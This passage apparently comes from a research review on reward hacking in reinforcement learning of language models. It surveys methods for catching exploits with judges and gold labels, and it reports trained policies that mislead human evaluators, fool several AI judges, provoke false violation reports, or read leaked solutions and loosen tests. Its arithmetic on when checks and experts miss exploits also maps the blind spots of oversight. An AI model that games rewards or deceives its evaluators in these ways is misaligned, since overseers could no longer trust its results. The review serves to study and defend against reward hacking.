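The starting policy also mattered, and restarting from the original policy in every round was the most reliable option. When each round continued from the previous policy, the average gold score did not rise above zero in the third and fourth rounds, even though the judge had new labels. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the policy's answers. A better judge can only reinforce good answers that the policy still produces. A developer who discovers exploitation late may therefore have to discard some of the training as well as repair the judge.

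### Reweighting old labels

Fresh labels are expensive, and some of the old ones may still be useful. The first judge learns from the starting policy's answers, but later it has to score the answers of a policy that writes differently. Ackermann, Ishida and Sugiyama (2025), in *Off-Policy Corrected Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, retrain the judge on the old comparisons, giving more weight to those that resemble the current policy's answers. The weight of a comparison between answers a and b is

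w = (new probability of a × new probability of b) / (old probability of a × old probability of b)

If both answers are twice as likely as before, their comparison counts four times as much. As the number of old labels grew, the retrained judge would approach the best judge of its kind for the current policy's answers. But when labels are limited, a few comparisons can receive very large weights, and the possible error grows with the largest weight.

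They tested the method on a summarization task, with an eight-billion-parameter model as the gold standard. They measured how often the gold standard preferred the policy's summary to a reference summary. A one-billion-parameter policy trained with ordinary RL reached 62.9 per cent, averaged over three seeds. The new method reached 71.4 per cent with two training stages and 73.6 per cent with three, without any new labels.

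These figures look like strong evidence for reweighting, but the method also changes the KL penalty. Each stage measures the penalty from the latest policy instead of the starting policy, which lets the policy move further. Single runs separate some of these changes:

| Training | Preferred to the reference (%) |
|---|---|
| Ordinary RL | 59.6 |
| Ordinary RL with the value network and optimizer reset | 60.0 |
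| Ordinary RL with the new KL penalty | 67.5 |
| Full method, two stages | 68.6 |
| Full method, three stages | 71.7 |

The new KL penalty alone accounts for about two thirds of the improvement in the three-stage run. The reweighting was also very mild, because Ackermann and colleagues raised the weights to the power of 0.001 to control the noise. A comparison that had become a million times more likely would count at most 1.4 per cent more than one whose probability had not changed. The retrained judge's training data was therefore almost the same as the first judge's, so the experiment provides little evidence about how well strong reweighting would work.

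Reweighting also can't help with an exploit that is missing from the old labels. If the starting policy produces the exploit once in 100,000 answers, 10,000 comparisons (20,000 answers) will probably include no example. A gold check during training can catch the exploit once it has become common.

### Learning a correction to a fixed judge

A test program cannot learn from gold labels, but a developer can train a separate model to correct the program's score. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) used this approach for agents in simulators in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*. In one simulator, self-driving cars are meant to keep traffic flowing on a highway, but the reward is the average speed. The trained cars block the on-ramp so no slower traffic can join. In another, an agent should water tomatoes in a grid, but all the tomatoes look watered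 when the agent stands at the sprinkler.

The method keeps the original reward and adds a learned correction g. In each round, an evaluator compares behaviour from the current policy with behaviour from a reference policy, which need not be good. The next policy trains on the corrected reward. In the traffic example, the evaluator would prefer ordinary driving to the blocked ramp, so g would learn to correct the original reward where it is too high.

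These preferences don't fully determine g, because a wrong ranking can be fixed by raising the better score or lowering the worse one. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues add two terms to the training loss. One keeps g near zero for pairs that the original reward ranks correctly. The other keeps g near zero for the better member of a wrongly ranked pair, so that most of the change lowers the worse one's score. Both terms weaken over the rounds, so g can eventually raise rewards that are too low as well.

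This preference for lowering scores suits the task of correcting exploits, which are overrated by definition. Without the two terms, g gave the reference policy's poor actions too much reward, and performance became less stable in all four simulators. With them, the method matched or beat every alternative by the end, including learning a reward from scratch. After two repairs, it led in three of the simulators and tied with the best alternative in the traffic simulator.

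In a simulator of insulin dosing for diabetes patients, performance eventually fell when a policy trained on the repaired reward for longer than usual. The true reward function supplied all the preferences, each experiment used three seeds, and none used language models. For a language model, the starting policy could serve as the reference, and comparing its honest failure with the trained policy's altered target would expose the exploit. Whether g would then generalize to other exploits depends on how it represents text, which these experiments did not test.

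### How the policy can steer the judge

Retraining creates a feedback loop, because the policy writes the answers from which the judge learns. Gauthier, Bach and Jordan (2026), in *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF*, analyse this loop mathematically. Let θ be the policy's parameters and φ the judge's parameters after retraining on that policy's answers. Let S(θ, φ) be the average judge score minus the KL penalty. When θ changes, S changes in two ways:

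total gradient = ∂S/∂θ + (∂S/∂φ)(dφ/dθ)

The first term is the ordinary policy gradient, which treats the judge as fixed. The second, called the *parameter-steering* term, accounts for how the policy's new answers change the judge. The method calculates dφ/dθ using the influence of each answer, which is how far the judge's parameters would move if that answer counted slightly more in retraining.

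Ordinary RL leaves out the second term, so it keeps moving the policy toward overrated answers even if the next retraining will lower their scores. By the time retraining has corrected one error in the judge, the policy may have moved to another region where the judge has few labels. Gauthier and colleagues call this failure *alignment collapse*. They argue that a policy trained on the total gradient would avoid overrated answers, because these lose their high scores after retraining.

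The exact second term is less reassuring than this argument suggests. It favours any answer that would raise the judge's future scores for the policy's outputs overall, which could include an answer that makes the judge overrate other answers. The remedy they test, *foresighted policy optimization*, uses a simpler term that considers only how retraining on an answer would change that answer's own score. For a judge trained by squared error, the new score is

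r − γ(r − U) × s

where r is the judge's score, U the true score, γ the strength of the correction, and s the squared size of the gradient of r with respect to φ, which measures how easily retraining changes the score. Suppose γ = 0.5 and s = 1. An exploit with r = 0.9 and U = 0.2 gets a new score of 0.55. A good answer with r = 0.6 and U = 0.8 gets 0.70, so the ranking is now right.

This version requires the true score of every answer. A second version estimates the error from the judge's last two checkpoints. If retraining has just lowered an answer's score, the method treats the answer as still overrated and lowers the score further. In the language-model experiment, this estimate had the right sign for 93 per cent of answers.

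That experiment used Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct as the policy and trained only the last layer of a small reward model. At each of 500 steps, the policy generated eight short answers to a prompt and was trained to imitate the one the reward model scored highest. The reward model was then trained on a gold comparison between that answer and a reference answer. After training, the language model Qwen3.5-9B compared the policies' answers on TruthfulQA's 817 questions, which test whether models repeat common falsehoods.

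| Version compared with ordinary retraining | Wins | Losses | Ties | Wins, excluding ties (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correction from true preferences | 440 | 256 | 121 | 63.2 |
| Correction estimated from two checkpoints | 242 | 201 | 374 | 54.6 |

The first comparison is uneven because the correction from true preferences used a gold comparison for each of the eight answers, or 4,000 over the run, whereas ordinary retraining and the estimated correction each used 500. The gold standard was also unusual. It scored each answer by its probability under the unchanged Llama model, so the correction favoured answers close to those of the starting policy. Part of the correction's advantage may therefore resemble that of a KL penalty. The second comparison uses the same number of labels for both methods, but its margin is small and each policy comes from a single training run.

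A simulation gives clearer evidence about what causes the loop. A policy chose points in ten dimensions, and a small neural network learned to predict their true scores. With ordinary retraining, the policy first approached the best point and then drifted away over 4,000 rounds. Using a larger network largely prevented this drift, and so did keeping all the old labels. Keeping the latest 500 labels instead of one did not consistently help. Wolf and colleagues also found that pooling labels helped, so keeping every gold label for later retraining is a sensible default.

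### Would random checks break the loop?

Randomly chosen gold checks would probably not break the loop if the developer used them only to retrain the judge. In every round of the simulation, the judge received correct labels on five new points sampled from the current policy, much as it would from random checks. The policy still drifted away when the judge was too small and forgot its old labels.

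The same checks should work better if they also correct the reward directly. With the doubly robust reward, an exploit earns no extra reward on average, even if the policy has steered the judge into overrating it, but the sampling noise remains. The developer must calculate the current step's rewards before retraining the judge, because otherwise a label could affect both the judge's score and its correction.

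Random checks also give an unbiased estimate of how often the current policy exploits the current judge. Checking 5 per cent of the 256 answers in each step yields about 128 verdicts in ten steps. If a tenth of all answers are exploits, the estimate will be within about five percentage points of the true rate, which is enough to notice a large increase after retraining. These conclusions are inferences from the formulas and the simulation. Gauthier and colleagues did not combine their retraining loop with a doubly robust reward.

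### Sending doubtful answers to a better judge

Random checks use many labels on answers that the judge already scores correctly. If the judge can estimate its own uncertainty, a developer can send only the uncertain cases to a better evaluator. *Ask a Strong LLM Judge when Your Reward Model is Uncertain* (Xu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) does this with pairs of answers. A fast reward model predicts how much better one answer is than the other and measures how far the pair lies from its training data. If that distance exceeds a threshold, a slower language model reasons about the pair and judges it instead.

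The method then computes each answer's advantage by averaging the differences between it and the other answers in its group. If answer A beats B by 1 and loses to C by 2, its advantage is (1 − 2)/2 = −0.5. A group of eight answers contains 28 pairs, so even a small share of doubtful pairs can require many calls to the slower judge.

The better judge can make a large difference on hard cases. On the hard part of RM-Bench, a test whose pairs differ subtly in content and misleadingly in style, one of the best reward models chose correctly 46.6 per cent of the time, which is worse than guessing. The reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 was right 78.9 per cent of the time. Xu and colleagues also found that their fast model was less accurate on pairs it was uncertain about. For the same number of calls, sending uncertain pairs to the better judge gave more accurate preferences and better policies than sending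 random pairs.

A judge may be confidently wrong about an exploit. The judge that accepts every answer containing "python" gives no sign of uncertainty. A learned judge may also be confident if an exploit closely resembles the good answers in its training data. Under a strict threshold, such answers have no chance of being checked, so an inverse-propensity correction can't make their reward right on average. Training may then make these answers more common without the better judge ever checking one.

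In their repair experiments, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested one alternative that chose the pairs about which the learned reward was most uncertain. Even with their improved training loss, this method needed more preferences than comparing the current policy with the reference policy, except in the traffic simulator. Comparisons with a reference policy keep the labels on the behaviour that training currently rewards, even when the judge is confident about it.

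A developer could reserve some labels for random checks of answers that the judge scores confidently. Suppose a tenth of the 256 answers in each step are exploits that the judge confidently accepts, and the expert checks 1 per cent of the confidently scored answers. The checks would catch about one exploit every four steps, which is enough to reveal a blind spot. But using these checks in the doubly robust reward would give each caught exploit a reward of −99. It makes more sense to treat a caught exploit as a warning and check similar answers more often.

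### Learning which majority votes to trust

A policy's own majority vote is an especially unreliable judge, because training on it can reinforce a mistake that most of the policy's answers share. In the experiments that led Wang and colleagues to CARE, policies trained on these votes improved at first and then collapsed. The votes became less accurate before the collapse. Leaving out every prompt with a wrong vote stabilized training, which shows that wrong votes were the main cause. Supplying true answers for randomly chosen prompts did not prevent the collapse.

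CARE uses each true answer twice, to reward the policy and to train two classifiers that decide what to do with other prompts. The classifiers look at the policy's internal activations, the lengths of its answers and how the votes are distributed. At each step, the method

- keeps the votes that the first classifier considers most reliable, and reduces their advantages in proportion to its doubt
- buys true answers for the remaining prompts where the second classifier expects them to change the update most, up to 20 per cent of all prompts
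- leaves the other prompts out of the update.

A true answer is worth more when the policy sometimes gets the problem right. Suppose five of eight answers agree on a wrong result, two are correct and one gives a different wrong result. Replacing the vote with the true answer changes the eight advantages by about 5.3, measured as the square root of the sum of the squared changes. If none of the eight answers is correct, the change is only about 2.8. The true answer then removes a harmful update, but there is no correct answer to reinforce.

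As reported earlier, CARE recovered far more of the lost accuracy than true answers to randomly chosen prompts did at the same budget. But its classifiers can still miss wrong votes. New labels come only from prompts whose votes the first classifier rates as unreliable, so a wrong vote that it rates as reliable goes straight into training. Labeling a few randomly chosen prompts as well would help find such votes.

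Other methods, which Wang and colleagues call semi-supervised, start with a fixed set of true answers and use it to select or construct labels for the remaining prompts. Collecting all the answers before training is simpler to organize, but the set can't be adapted to the prompts that are difficult for the policy later in training, whereas CARE chooses new prompts at every step.

### Using gold labels to decide how hard to optimize

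The most modest option is to leave the judge and its rewards unchanged and use a small gold sample to decide when to stop optimizing. This is easiest with best-of-n selection, because the policy stays fixed and the same labels can be used for every n.

Rank the policy's answers to each prompt by the judge's score. The best of n random answers falls below rank u with probability uⁿ, where u runs from 0 for the lowest score to 1 for the highest. Suppose gold labels show the following:

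| Rank by the judge's score | Share correct according to the gold standard |
|---|---|
| Lowest 50 per cent | 20 per cent |
| Next 40 per cent | 60 per cent |
| Next 9 per cent | 70 per cent |
| Highest 1 per cent | 10 per cent |

Most of the highest-ranked answers are exploits. With n = 8, the selected answer comes from these four bands with probabilities of 0.4, 42.7, 49.2 and 7.7 per cent, so it is correct about 61 per cent of the time. The same calculation works for any other n.

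| n | 1 | 4 | 8 | 16 | 64 | 256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct (%) | 40 | 59 | 61 | 59 | 42 | 15 |

Labelling 20 random answers from each band, 80 in all, would be enough to show that n = 8 is better than n = 64, because the difference is 19 percentage points with a standard error of about 5. It would not be enough to distinguish n = 4 from n = 16, but that choice hardly affects accuracy. Sampling by band matters because 80 labels spread evenly over all answers would probably include only one from the highest 1 per cent.

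RL needs more labels because the policy changes, so labels on its early answers may be of little use for judging later ones. A developer can save several checkpoints and label a random sample of answers from each. If 40 per cent of answers are correct at one checkpoint and 35 per cent at another, the developer needs about 750 independent labels from each for the difference to be twice its standard error. That total of 1,500 labels is slightly more than Li and colleagues used in a full run of the low-pass rule at its usual budget, and that run nearly eliminated exploits.

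Choosing the strength well also can't raise the gold score above the best that the existing judge allows. Ackermann and colleagues tried different strengths of the KL penalty in ordinary RL. The best setting raised the gold score, but not as high as their full method did with a retrained judge and a moving KL penalty.

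## How far results with a gold standard apply to human experts

In the experiments by Li and colleagues and by Moya and colleagues, the gold labels were exact and arrived immediately. Li and colleagues assume that their gold standard is reliable and that any errors it makes are independent of the policy. Human experts make mistakes, disagree, get tired, answer late and skip hard cases. Most of these differences make the method look better in simulation than it would with people, but a few have the opposite effect.

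### Exploits that the expert misses

Suppose experts miss a share e of the exploits they check. Under the doubly robust reward, which divides each observed correction by the checking probability p, a missed exploit keeps its reward of 1. With p = 0.05 and e = 0.2, the expert catches an exploit with probability 0.04, so the exploit's average reward is 0.04 × (−19) + 0.96 × 1 = 0.2. In general, the average is e instead of 0, because the corrected reward is an unbiased estimate of the expert's judgment rather than of the truth.

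A harsher penalty can make up for misses that happen at random. If a caught exploit gets a reward of c instead of 0, the average reward for an exploit is e + (1 − e)c, where e is the share of exploits missed. With e = 0.2, this is below the reward for failure whenever c is below −0.25.

No penalty helps with an exploit that fools the expert every time, because the expert never applies the penalty. Suppose a policy that writes programs has two exploits. It can overwrite the test, which the expert always notices, or write code that fails only on rare inputs, which the expert always misses. The overwritten test earns 0 on average and the broken code earns 1. If overwritten tests make up 8 per cent of answers at the start and broken code 2 per cent, the miss rate e is 20 per cent. Training might then reduce overwritten tests to 1 per cent and increase broken code to 6 per cent. The expert's verdicts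 would show exploitation falling from 8 to 1 per cent of answers, while the true rate fell only from 10 to 7 per cent. The miss rate would have risen to 86 per cent, even though the expert was just as careful as before.

In a simulation with an exact verifier, no answer can fool both the judge and the verifier, so the results are too favourable. The size of the error depends less on the initial miss rate than on whether the policy can find answers that fool both the judge and the human expert.

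### Disagreement between experts

Experts may also disagree about a borderline answer without any of them favouring a particular exploit. If we take the average verdict of all qualified experts as the true score, one randomly chosen expert is right on average, and disagreement adds only noise. Let g be the average verdict on an answer and v the variance of individual verdicts around it. The variance of the doubly robust reward becomes

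((1 − p)/p) × (g − J)² + v/p

The new term, v/p, grows as the checks become rarer. If one expert in ten rejects a correct answer, then g = 0.9 and v = 0.09. The answer's reward would have no variance with a perfect gold standard, but with these experts the variance is about 2.0 at p = 0.05 and 0.35 at p = 0.28. If 30 per cent of accepted answers are exploits that the experts always catch, wrongful rejections at this rate add about a quarter to the total noise at p = 0.05. The added noise would make training less steady, and Li and colleagues found that noise of this sort reduced accuracy. However, it doesn't push the policy toward any particular wrong answer.

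Second opinions help with random mistakes, but not with exploits that every expert misses. If three experts each independently miss an exploit 20 per cent of the time, their majority vote misses it about 10 per cent of the time, for three times the work.

### Tired, late and missing verdicts

Experts miss more exploits as they tire over the working day. If the developer shuffles the queue, this affects all kinds of answer equally and only makes e larger. If the experts leave the longest answers until last, they miss long exploits more often than short ones, which rewards the policy for writing longer answers.

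Skipping a hard case does as much damage as getting it wrong if training treats skipped answers as unchecked. If experts skip a share s of the exploits sent to them, exploits receive an average reward of s even when every verdict is correct. If experts skip 20 per cent of exploits and miss 20 per cent of the rest, the average reward is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. Dividing by the overall rate of returned labels doesn't fix this, because experts probably skip exploits more often than plain correct answers. A developer could send skipped cases to another expert or count them as rejections. Counting them as rejections would teach the policy to write answers that are easy to check, but would also discourage some correct answers that are hard to check.

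Late verdicts matter because the policy keeps changing. Li and colleagues' runs took about two hours for 40 steps, or three minutes per step. An expert who starts at once and needs 15 minutes would return each verdict five steps late. The developer can pause training until the verdict arrives, or train on the judge's score now and apply the correction later. If training continues, the policy may write the exploit twice as often by the time the verdict arrives. The correction should then count double, since each label now stands for twice as many answers. Large weights add noise, and training on the judge's score has meanwhile reinforced the exploit for five steps. The same delay would do less harm in a run whose steps take hours.

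Many experts find it easier to say which of two answers is better than to score either one. A comparison can't supply G in the doubly robust formula, because it reveals only which score is higher. If both answers are exploits, the expert still has to choose one, and training reinforces the more convincing exploit. Letting the expert reject both avoids that problem, but simulations that reveal an exact score for each checked answer still assume more information than comparisons provide.

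People also have advantages that the simulations leave out. An exact verifier returns one bit per answer, whereas an expert who spots an altered target can explain what is wrong, and a developer can then fix the judge for all later answers. An expert may also notice a kind of cheating that nobody thought to define in advance. Reading a group of answers to one prompt should be quicker than reading as many unrelated answers, because the expert has to understand the problem only once, and this would favour methods that check whole groups.

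### The cost in working hours

A run of 300 steps, with 32 prompts per step and eight answers per prompt, produces 76,800 answers. Checking 5 per cent of them takes 3,840 labels. At 15 minutes per label, that is 960 hours, or 24 working weeks for one person. Each step needs about 13 labels, or 3.2 hours of work, so if a step takes three minutes, 64 experts would have to work at once to keep pace.

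If the judge accepts half of all answers, checking only the accepted ones, where exploits are, at the same rate would halve the number of labels. At 15 minutes per label, an expert would have needed about 340 hours to label each of the low-pass rule's LeetCode runs at the usual budget, and 114 hours for the run with multiplied corrections.

Doubling the number of labels roughly halves the sampling noise but doesn't change e. Experts may lower e if they spend twice as long on each label, though this doesn't reduce the sampling noise. When their main problem is an exploit that looks right at a glance, the developer should probably have them spend longer on each answer, even if they check fewer answers.

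### How often trained models mislead people

Wen, Zhong and colleagues measured miss rates with real people in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). They trained seven-billion-parameter models on two tasks. In one, the policy read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, it wrote programs for algorithmic problems. For the questions, the judge was either a reward model that imitated people's verdicts on such arguments or a general one trained on users' preferences between chatbots. For the programs, the judge ran only the two simplest tests of each problem, because a pilot study had found that people check programs with a few simple tests.

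They then hired 35 evaluators for the questions and ten students with programming experience for the programs. The evaluators had three minutes per question or ten minutes per program and did not know whether an answer came from the original or the trained policy. The table shows how often they approved wrong answers, counting only problems that both policies got wrong.

| Task and judge | Original policy (%) | Trained policy (%) |
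|---|---|---|
| Questions, judge trained on verdicts about arguments | 41.0 | 65.1 |
| Questions, judge trained on general preferences | 46.7 | 70.2 |
| Programs, two simplest tests | 29.6 | 47.9 |

Training barely improved correctness, but evaluators' approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points. The evaluators weren't careless, since they spent slightly longer on the trained policy's programs (558 seconds against 540) and wrote slightly more tests for them. The policy's wrong programs still tended to pass those tests, which it had never seen in training, and were harder to read. One wrong program passed every test the evaluator wrote but only 26.8 per cent of the full tests, compared with 58.3 per cent for the original policy's program. When answering questions, the trained policy became better at inventing evidence and keeping a false argument consistent.

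If these evaluators had supplied the gold labels for the programs, an exploit would have earned about 0.30 on average under the doubly robust reward at the start and 0.48 by the end. By the simple threshold, random checks with the reflected penalty need to catch more than half of exploits. To do that, they would have had to cover 71 per cent of accepted answers at the start and 96 per cent at the end. With the miss rates on questions after training, even checking every accepted answer would catch too few exploits.

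The real miss rate on exploits could be higher still, because the table covers all wrong answers, not only those the judge accepted. On programs, the evaluators' verdicts had a correlation of 0.59 with the two-test judge's and only 0.49 with the truth, as measured by the full test suite. Two evaluators had a correlation of 0.63 with each other. Because people's verdicts were closer to the judge's than to the truth, people were more likely than usual to accept a wrong answer that the judge had accepted.

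Wen and colleagues also trained policies on true correctness. Those policies became more accurate and misled people far less often when wrong, which suggests that training on the flawed reward caused the others to mislead. But the evaluators judged only finished policies, and a policy trained with their verdicts as gold labels might have learned something different. The policies are also small by current standards, and the evaluators had little time. Groups of three to five people with no time limit produced the true answers to the reading questions, so people can supply good gold labels for this task when they have enough time.

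Wen and colleagues warn that a developer who checks on training by reading a few outputs can be misled in the same way as the evaluators.

### Errors that many evaluators share

Later work with language models as judges shows how far a shared error can spread. In *More Convincing, Not More Correct* (Zhou, 2026), a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model wrote several answers to each school mathematics problem and judged them without seeing the solutions. Training then made the accepted answers more likely than the rejected ones. The model's approval of its own answers rose from 72 to 94 per cent, while its accuracy stayed at about 20 per cent.

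Zhou then gave the same answers to judges that had not been used in training. The table shows the share of wrong answers each judge accepted in the run with the mildest result.

| Judge | Before training (%) | After training (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The policy itself (Qwen3-4B) | 65.1 | 90.6 |
| Qwen3-14B | 56.9 | 76.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 48.0 | 56.8 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 76.4 | 91.8 |
| Qwen3-4B, Llama and Gemma all accept | 43.8 | 55.2 |

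Although the policy had trained only on its own verdicts, a larger judge and judges from other developers all became easier to fool. When Zhou used agreement among the three families as the training reward, the share of wrong answers that fooled all three rose from 41 to 73 per cent. Qwen3-14B was not part of that reward, and the share of wrong answers it accepted rose from 56 to 85 per cent.

The policy in these runs had to answer without reasoning first, which kept its accuracy low. When it could reason, the gap between approval and accuracy was only about 9 to 13 points. In a repetition with a Gemma policy, three of five runs showed the effect.

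Qwen3-4B still accepted 71.9 per cent of the wrong answers when told to recompute the solution, but only 1.2 per cent when it had to write down its own answer before using the one under review. A judge that works independently accepts a wrong answer only if it makes the same mistake itself, so its miss rate can't exceed its own error rate on the problem. Weak judges gain nothing from this procedure. On programming tasks, a 1.7-billion-parameter judge did worse with it because most of its own solutions were wrong.

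Zhou did not test any people, but the argument should also apply to any expert who solves the problem before reading the policy's answer. Solving the problem first would make each label more expensive, and it works better for problems with a single answer to compare than for essays or medical advice.

Weak and strong rubric judges also make similar kinds of errors. Mahmoud and colleagues had GPT-5.4 explain 53,447 cases in which a judge credited a criterion that their panel of three stronger models rejected, and sorted the explanations. In 36 per cent of cases the judge had accepted only part of a multi-part requirement, in 35 per cent it had treated something unstated as stated, and in 29 per cent it had matched the criterion too loosely. The weak judge made about seven times as many of these errors as the strong one, but in nearly the same proportions. A better evaluator may therefore make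 the same kinds of exploitable errors, but less often.

The panel agreed with human graders about as well as human graders usually agree with each other, scoring 79 to 81 out of 100 on a measure that balances wrongful acceptances against wrongful rejections, so it is a reasonable stand-in for a typical grader. But the panel and the graders may still disagree on the answers a policy learns to write when it is trained on a judge's scores.

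### A judge that people contradicted

A small sample of human labels can expose a reward model's errors when the humans don't share them. In *PROBE*, Mishra, Sharma and colleagues (2026) trained a model to play a customer and provoke a flight-booking assistant into breaking its company's rules. This customer model earned a reward for each violation. Programs detected violations of 16 rules. During training, a language model judged the other four, which included the rule that the assistant must get the customer's confirmation before changing a booking.

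Two of the paper's authors then labelled 208 of the cases that involved these four rules and disagreed on one. Of the 207 they agreed on, the judge had reported a violation in 159 (77 per cent) and the two authors in 42 (20 per cent). Only 24 per cent of the judge's reports were right, and none of its reports about missing confirmations were.

Under GRPO, the number of missing confirmations that the judge reported grew from 133 to 302 between checkpoints. A program that looked for changes made without confirmation found none at any checkpoint. The policy had learned to produce conversations that the judge wrongly flagged as violations. Before the human check, Mishra and colleagues had tested only whether the judge repeated its own verdicts, which it did more than 90 per cent of the time on 50 conversations. A judge that is wrong in the same way every time passes such a test, and a policy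 can exploit its errors.

At 15 minutes each, 208 verdicts would take 52 hours, a small fraction of the time needed to provide labels throughout a training run. The two annotators agreed almost perfectly, which suggests that random disagreement can be tiny when the rules are clear. But both helped design the study, so outsiders might agree less, and two people who understand a rule the same way can make the same mistake about it. Mishra and colleagues used the verdicts only to evaluate the judge, not in training.

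### Checking in a production run

Developers already check for exploits during large training runs, mostly using models instead of people. Xiaomi's *MiMo-V2.6* (2026) describes training two large models on programming and other tasks done with software tools. A common exploit was to look up a published solution. For example, when asked to fix a bug in pytest, a widely used testing program, the policy installed a newer version and read the fix in its source code.

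Xiaomi removed traces of solutions from the training environments, blocked network access and had a separate model search for remaining ways to cheat. It repeated the clean-up until that model found no more. During training, staff also audited the policy's attempts offline and closed the gaps they found. On most programming tasks, another model compared all the attempts at a problem, inspected the code and could run its own tests. If it confirmed that an attempt depended on a leaked answer, it reset the reward to 0, and training computed the advantages from the corrected rewards. A confirmed exploit therefore earned the same reward as a failure. This mild penalty worked unreliably in Li and colleagues' runs.

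The share of attempts with a confirmed exploit stayed below 2 per cent throughout. This is consistent with successful checking but doesn't establish that the checking worked. Xiaomi doesn't report the same measure for a run without the correction, so the clean-up alone might have kept exploitation just as rare. The figure also counts only exploits that the checks found, which leaves out any that fooled the grading model. If the checks found half of all exploits, the true share could have been nearly 4 per cent.

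Xiaomi compared runs of the smaller model with and without the grading model. Without it, attempts grew longer, the pass rate stopped improving, and audits found more code that hid errors or loosened checks to get past the tests. This is evidence that the grading improved training. But the grading model also shifted reward toward the better passing solutions, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of catching exploits. It also doesn't include the share of exploits.

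A model did this work because the run was so large. Each step used 1,568 prompts with 16 attempts at each, or about 25,000 attempts. Checking 5 per cent of them would take about 1,250 labels and, at 15 minutes each, more than 310 hours of work per step. Even 15 minutes is too short, because an average attempt ran to more than 100,000 tokens, about the length of a novel. For the larger model, grading took 12.7 per cent of an RL budget of 2.6 million dollars, or about 330,000 dollars.

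### What simulations make possible

A full measurement with human experts would take far more of their time than providing the labels for training. At 15 minutes per answer, experts would need 2,560 hours to label all 10,240 answers from one of Li and colleagues' runs, and about 100,000 hours for the 39 runs whose outcomes the researchers tried to predict. An experimenter using human experts would have to measure only a few runs and a sample of answers from each, although results can differ widely between seeds.

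Repeated runs also let an experimenter change one thing at a time, as Li and colleagues did with the penalty. With human labels, two such runs could have differed because the labelers had changed or were tired.

Failures with a gold standard are more likely than successes to carry over to human experts. If randomly checking a third of accepted answers can't stop an exploit when every label is correct and immediate, the same rule is unlikely to work better with experts who miss some exploits and answer late. If a method works with perfect labels, a developer still has to find out how much error and delay it can tolerate.

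### Tests that come closer to human experts

The least demanding test adds errors to the gold labels of an existing experiment and takes a few hours of computing per run. An experimenter could flip a share of the labels at random in one run, and in another produce the same number of errors by always passing one kind of exploit. The two runs should end differently, according to the arithmetic above, even though their labels are equally accurate on average at the start. Cai and colleagues flipped a judge's verdicts at random, and Egashira and colleagues built repeatable errors into a judge, but those errors affected the ordinary reward, not a sparse set of trusted labels.

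A more realistic version of the experiment needs three evaluators. For programming problems, the judge could run two tests, the gold labels could be based on ten tests, and the full suite could measure the outcome without affecting training. The policy might then learn to write programs that pass the ten tests and fail the rest, and the experimenter would see this. Mahmoud and colleagues trained on one judge and measured with a stronger panel, but had no evaluator of intermediate strength to supply occasional corrections.

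Delay is nearly as easy to simulate, by holding back each label for a set number of steps. It takes more programming, because the software has to store old answers and weight their corrections. Xiaomi's software already trains on answers up to four updates old, so some delay is evidently workable in production, although this example doesn't cover late corrections to the answers' rewards.

The next option, which takes more work, is to have people judge a sample of outputs from before and after training. Wen and colleagues did this with 150 hours of human work, and Mishra and colleagues did a smaller version for a judge. An experimenter who has an exact verifier can choose 100 known exploits from each stage, mix them with correct answers and count how many the experts miss. If they miss 20 of 100, the miss rate is 20 per cent, give or take 8 points. Judging the 200 exploits would take 50 hours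 at 15 minutes each, plus the time for the correct answers. Comparing the two stages would show whether e rises as the policy learns.

The most expensive test uses experts' verdicts in the reward during training. It should first be run on a task that also has an exact verifier, such as programming problems with a full test suite, even though nobody would need experts there in practice. The experts supply the few labels used in training, and the verifier checks every answer at almost no cost. With the label counts from Li and colleagues' LeetCode runs, a run of 40 steps would take about 110 to 350 hours of expert time, and three seeds would take three times as much. Comparing this with a parallel run that uses exact labels for the same number of answers per step would show how much is lost by using experts.
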